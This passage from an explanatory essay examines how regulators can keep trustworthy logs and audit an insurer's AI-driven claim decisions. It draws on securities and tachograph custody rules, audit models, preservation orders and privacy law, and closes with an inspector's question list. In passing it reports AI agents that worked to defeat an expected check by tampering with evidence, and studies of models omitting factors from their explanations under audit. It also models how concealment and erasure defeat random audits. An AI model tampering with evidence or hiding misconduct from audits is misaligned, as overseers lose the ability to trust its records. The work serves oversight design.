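Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. This would give an outsider a legal basis for access that METR lacked at OpenAI. An auditor who only checks that a logging procedure exists would approve a false log, so how much the audits reveal about logs will depend on whether auditors choose the records themselves and have anything from outside the developer to compare them with.

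None of the three laws covers an insurer that merely uses a model. In the United States, the insurer's log falls under older rules on health data. The HIPAA Security Rule requires the insurer to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but largely lets it choose the methods.

### Custody rules for brokers and lorries

Regulators in other fields have dealt with untrustworthy record-keepers for decades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep many business communications for three years and their main ledgers for six. Brokers must either store electronic records where nobody can rewrite or erase them, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion.

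In case a firm won't hand over its records, the rule also requires someone with access to the storage to promise regulators in writing to provide them on request. This had to be an outside party until 2022, when the SEC amended the rule to let a broker appoint one of its own senior executives instead. Brokers no longer have to give an outsider access to sensitive data, but the rule is weaker when the whole firm is under suspicion. A regulator that copied this rule for the insurer should require an outside party, who could have produced the Tesla snapshot without anyone at Tesla having to find it.

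Secure storage does not help with records that never reach it. In September 2022 the SEC fined 15 brokers and an affiliated adviser more than $1.1 billion in total for failing to keep business messages that staff had sent on their personal phones. The messages had never reached the brokers' archives. Some of the evidence came from the phones of a sample of employees, which served as a second record.

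Lorries in the EU carry a tachograph, a device that records driving and rest times so that inspectors can catch drivers who work too long. Custody rules divide control of the device among drivers, haulage companies, workshops and inspectors, giving each group its own type of smart card with different rights. Only approved workshops may calibrate the device, and they seal its connection to the motion sensor on the gearbox.

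The best evidence on tampering dates from 1998, when tachographs still wrote on paper charts. That year Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, surveyed 1,060 British convictions. In *Security Engineering* he reports that about 70% of the offences involved no tampering. For example, two drivers might swap lorries halfway through a journey so that each one's charts looked legal. About 20% involved interference with the signal or power that reached the instrument, and 6% involved the instrument itself. The survey covers only frauds that led to convictions, so it may miss the clever ones. Still, it suggests that a better seal would have prevented only a minority of these frauds.

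Digital tachographs made the stored data harder to alter, so drivers put magnets on the sensor instead, which made the device record a rest while the lorry was moving. Since October 2012 the EU has required new tachographs to check the sensor against an independent source of motion data in the same vehicle. Newer models also save satellite positions and can send a short list of warning signs by radio to roadside inspectors, who use it to decide which lorries to stop. Inspectors can't issue a fine from the list automatically, and must normally delete it within three hours.

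An insurance regulator could adopt the same arrangement. Every day, the insurer's log machine would send the regulator the number of entries, any gaps and any change to the log settings, but no medical data. The regulator would use these reports to decide which insurers to visit first.

### Why more audits can mean more concealment

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models agents that can hide misconduct from random audits. In the standard economics of crime, misconduct stops when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a heavy penalty makes up for rare inspections. That reasoning fails when the offender can alter the evidence.

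In simplified notation, let g be the gain from a violation, a the chance of an audit and F the fine. The offender picks a level of concealment c, which costs k(c) and leaves evidence that an audit would find with probability s(c). The offender's expected profit is

g − k(c) − a · s(c) · F

Deterrence requires this to be zero or less for every possible c. The lowest audit rate that achieves it is the largest value, over all c, of

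(g − k(c)) / (s(c) · F)

The model is about a provider overseeing AI agents, but the mechanisms also apply to people. Suppose the insurer would save $100,000 by refusing claims without medical review, and the fine is $1 million. It can make no attempt to hide the fraud, or it can spend $40,000 forging approvals so well that an audit has only a 25% chance of finding it.

| Chance of an audit | Expected profit if it hides nothing | Expected profit if it forges approvals | What it does | Chance that it is caught |
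| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | $60,000 | $50,000 | Violates openly | 4% |
| 8% | $20,000 | $40,000 | Forges approvals | 2% |
| 16% | −$60,000 | $20,000 | Forges approvals | 4% |
| 25% | −$150,000 | −$2,500 | Follows the rules | None |

When the regulator doubles its audits from 4% to 8%, it catches this insurer half as often. A second insurer, which could save only $55,000 by violating, stops at 8%. But an official who looked only at the number of violations found would greatly overestimate how much more honest the industry had become.

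A fine of $10 million would reduce the necessary audit rate from 24% to 2.4%, but only if some evidence survives. If the insurer can erase everything for $50,000, it keeps the other $50,000 of its gain, whatever the audit rate or fine. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when an offender can erase the evidence for less than the gain, neither audits nor sanctions can deter every type of offender. The regulator then has to improve the evidence, reduce the gain or make concealment harder.

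Relying on rare audits and large fines has another weakness. If offenders can find out in advance whom the regulator will audit, the regulator must audit at some minimum rate, however large the fine. It should therefore choose whom to audit late and by lottery.

The model fits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, though it does not show how real insurers behave. In that attack, the agents expected a check and worked to defeat it. The worst penalty they anticipated was disqualification, so they had nothing to lose on tasks they could not solve legitimately. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the incident separately and also finds that a more credible check gives agents a stronger reason to tamper with evidence.

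How a regulator chooses whom to audit can also affect how honestly companies report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies a related problem in language models that report the factors behind their answers. When the chance of an audit rose with what a model reported, models left out more of the factors that had mattered. A minimum audit rate that did not depend on the report restored full honesty in a simulated rational agent, but the evidence from five real models was weaker. Similarly, a regulator that mainly visits insurers with many reported incidents gives all insurers a reason to report fewer.

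Buying software to read more logs may not help if nobody can follow up the alarms. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. At the 40 false alarms a day estimated earlier for one insurer, a regulator with 50 insurers would get 2,000 a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 60 people.

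Regulators also need their own computing capacity, so that they don't depend on the company they are investigating for the means to read the evidence. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), Hall and Thompson describe how METR's team repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on its use of OpenAI's models, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

### Penalties for missing records

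The model's main implication for regulators is that they should penalise missing records. If an audit is certain to reveal a gap, and the fine for a gap is $1 million, erasing everything stops being profitable for the insurer once the audit rate reaches 5%. But if no checkpoint or second record shows that entry 7,412 existed, the insurer can erase it without being fined. Fines for missing records therefore can't replace witnesses, and work best alongside them.

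The fine for a missing log should also be at least as large as the fine for whatever the log might have shown. Otherwise, a company could reduce its fine by deleting the log. The AI Act meets this condition only partly. A large company that fails to keep the required logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is also the maximum for most other breaches. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. A company can therefore face a smaller fine for handing over a doctored log than for admitting that the log is gone.

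American federal courts are even more lenient toward a party that loses electronic evidence. They can tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party only if they find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The Benavides case showed that intent is hard to prove even when the opponent recovers the file.

The case against strict fines is that honest companies lose records too. A single flipped bit ruined a Certificate Transparency log, and a $1 million fine for each such accident would mostly punish companies for bad luck. The regulator could instead presume that the missing entry would have supported the member in the affected claims, and reserve large fines for gaps the company knew about and did not report.

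A company that expects leniency for confessing has less to fear from the original violation. Gans and Holden find that leniency sometimes cannot both deter violations and encourage disclosure, and that a separate penalty for carrying on after a breach can work better. For the insurer, that penalty could be a fine that grows with every day between discovering a gap and reporting it. The regulator would need the insurer's own alarms and emails to establish when it discovered the gap.

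### Preservation orders

Once a dispute has begun, a court can order a company to stop deleting records. The largest test so far of this power over AI logs is *New York Times v. OpenAI*. The newspaper sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted chats in which ChatGPT might have reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

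The order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, so most chats deleted in the meantime were already gone. The order also didn't cover business customers with zero data retention agreements. If the insurer had such an agreement, an order like this would not have preserved the provider's copy of the insurer's requests.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. The objection has some merit, since the court made it keep the private conversations of a vast number of people to settle a dispute about newspaper articles. OpenAI stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

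The parties then disputed which chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI had agreed to a sample of 20 million, but wanted to search it and produce only the chats that seemed relevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. This was probably the right decision for the evidence, because a party that runs the search also decides what counts as a match. But a random sample of surviving chats can't represent those that users had deleted, and people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have deleted more than others.

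A preservation order prevents deletion only if the company obeys it, and it does nothing to prevent alteration. The court had no fingerprint of OpenAI's logs from before the dispute. A judge could reduce this problem by ordering the company to lodge a checkpoint of the preserved data within a day or two, which would expose any change made during the years a case like this can take.

### Retention and privacy

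The conflict in the OpenAI case arises with every log of people's private affairs. European law limits how long a company may keep personal data and lets people ask the company to erase it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

The same privacy law can help preserve evidence. A company may decline to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep. A member who needs the data for a claim can ask the insurer to keep them but stop using them for anything else. Members can also demand a copy of their data, which the insurer must normally provide within a month. A member who does so soon after a refusal gets a copy that the insurer cannot later edit.

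For everyone else, the insurer can delete different parts of an entry at different times. The periods below are only suggestions, because the right ones depend on how long members have to sue.

| Part of the entry | How long to keep it | What an inspector can still check afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full text of messages, invoices and replies | Two years, or until any dispute ends | Whether a copy that someone else kept is genuine |
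| Time, claim number, action, amount, rule and approver | Seven years | How many entries there were, and in what order |
| Salted fingerprint | As long as the log exists | The same, for as long as the fingerprint remains |

If an operator deletes an entry's content but keeps its fingerprint, the rest of the log can still be verified. However, outsiders could work out a short entry from an unsalted fingerprint by guessing until one guess matches, so European regulators tend to treat such a fingerprint as personal data as long as somebody can link it to a person.

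Destroying the salt prevents guessing, but then nobody can use the fingerprint to confirm a surviving copy. The insurer can avoid this by printing the salt and the exact text of the entry on the member's letter before it deletes its own copies. Only the member could then prove what the entry contained, and could choose whether to do so.

A log that never holds the content gives even more privacy, but it lets inspectors check less. Sharif's format keeps only a hash of each tool call's parameters, so it leaves out the amounts an inspector needs to check the $2,000 rule. The insurer should record the few fields its rules depend on in plain text and hash the rest.

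### The questions an inspector should ask

The order matters, because records may expire during the inspection and some answers are useless until the inspector knows the earlier ones.

1. Whose account must this log be able to contradict? The inspector should answer this before the visit. If the suspect is the insurer, assurances from its IT department, its auditors and its lawyers all come from the same party.
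2. What will the company delete next, and who can stop it? A log that keeps entries for exactly six months loses 10,000 of them every day. The inspector should order a halt on arrival and have the company lodge a checkpoint the same day.
3. Which people and systems decide claims? The answer should cover every agent and model, including those the company says it only tests. Invoices from model providers are a good check on it.
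4. Can somebody retrieve one entry now? The inspector brings a member's refusal letter and watches a member of staff find the matching entry. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies have a retention policy but can't show that it covers the AI system or that anyone knows how to get the logs out.
5. Do the entries contain the fields that the rules depend on? If not, the inspector can skip most of the remaining questions about those rules and report the missing fields.
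6. Who can write, change or delete entries, or turn logging off? The inspector should ask for the accounts and keys by name, then have someone try to delete a test entry from the agent's account and from an administrator's.
7. Which outsider holds checkpoints, and since when? The inspector should get them directly from that outsider. Entries from before the first checkpoint have no protection against the company.
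8. Who keeps a second record of the same events? It is worth asking who pays that party, who can delete its copies and how soon they expire.
9. Do the two records agree? The inspector draws the sample after the latest checkpoint, mostly from the cases the company would most want to hide, and compares the records in both directions.
10. Which gaps had the company already reported? The inspector compares the company's reports with the gaps from question 9 and looks hardest at the unreported ones.
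11. Does the evidence support each of the company's statements, contradict it or leave it undecidable? For every undecidable statement, the inspector should name the missing record, who had a duty to keep it and the date by which the company must start keeping it.
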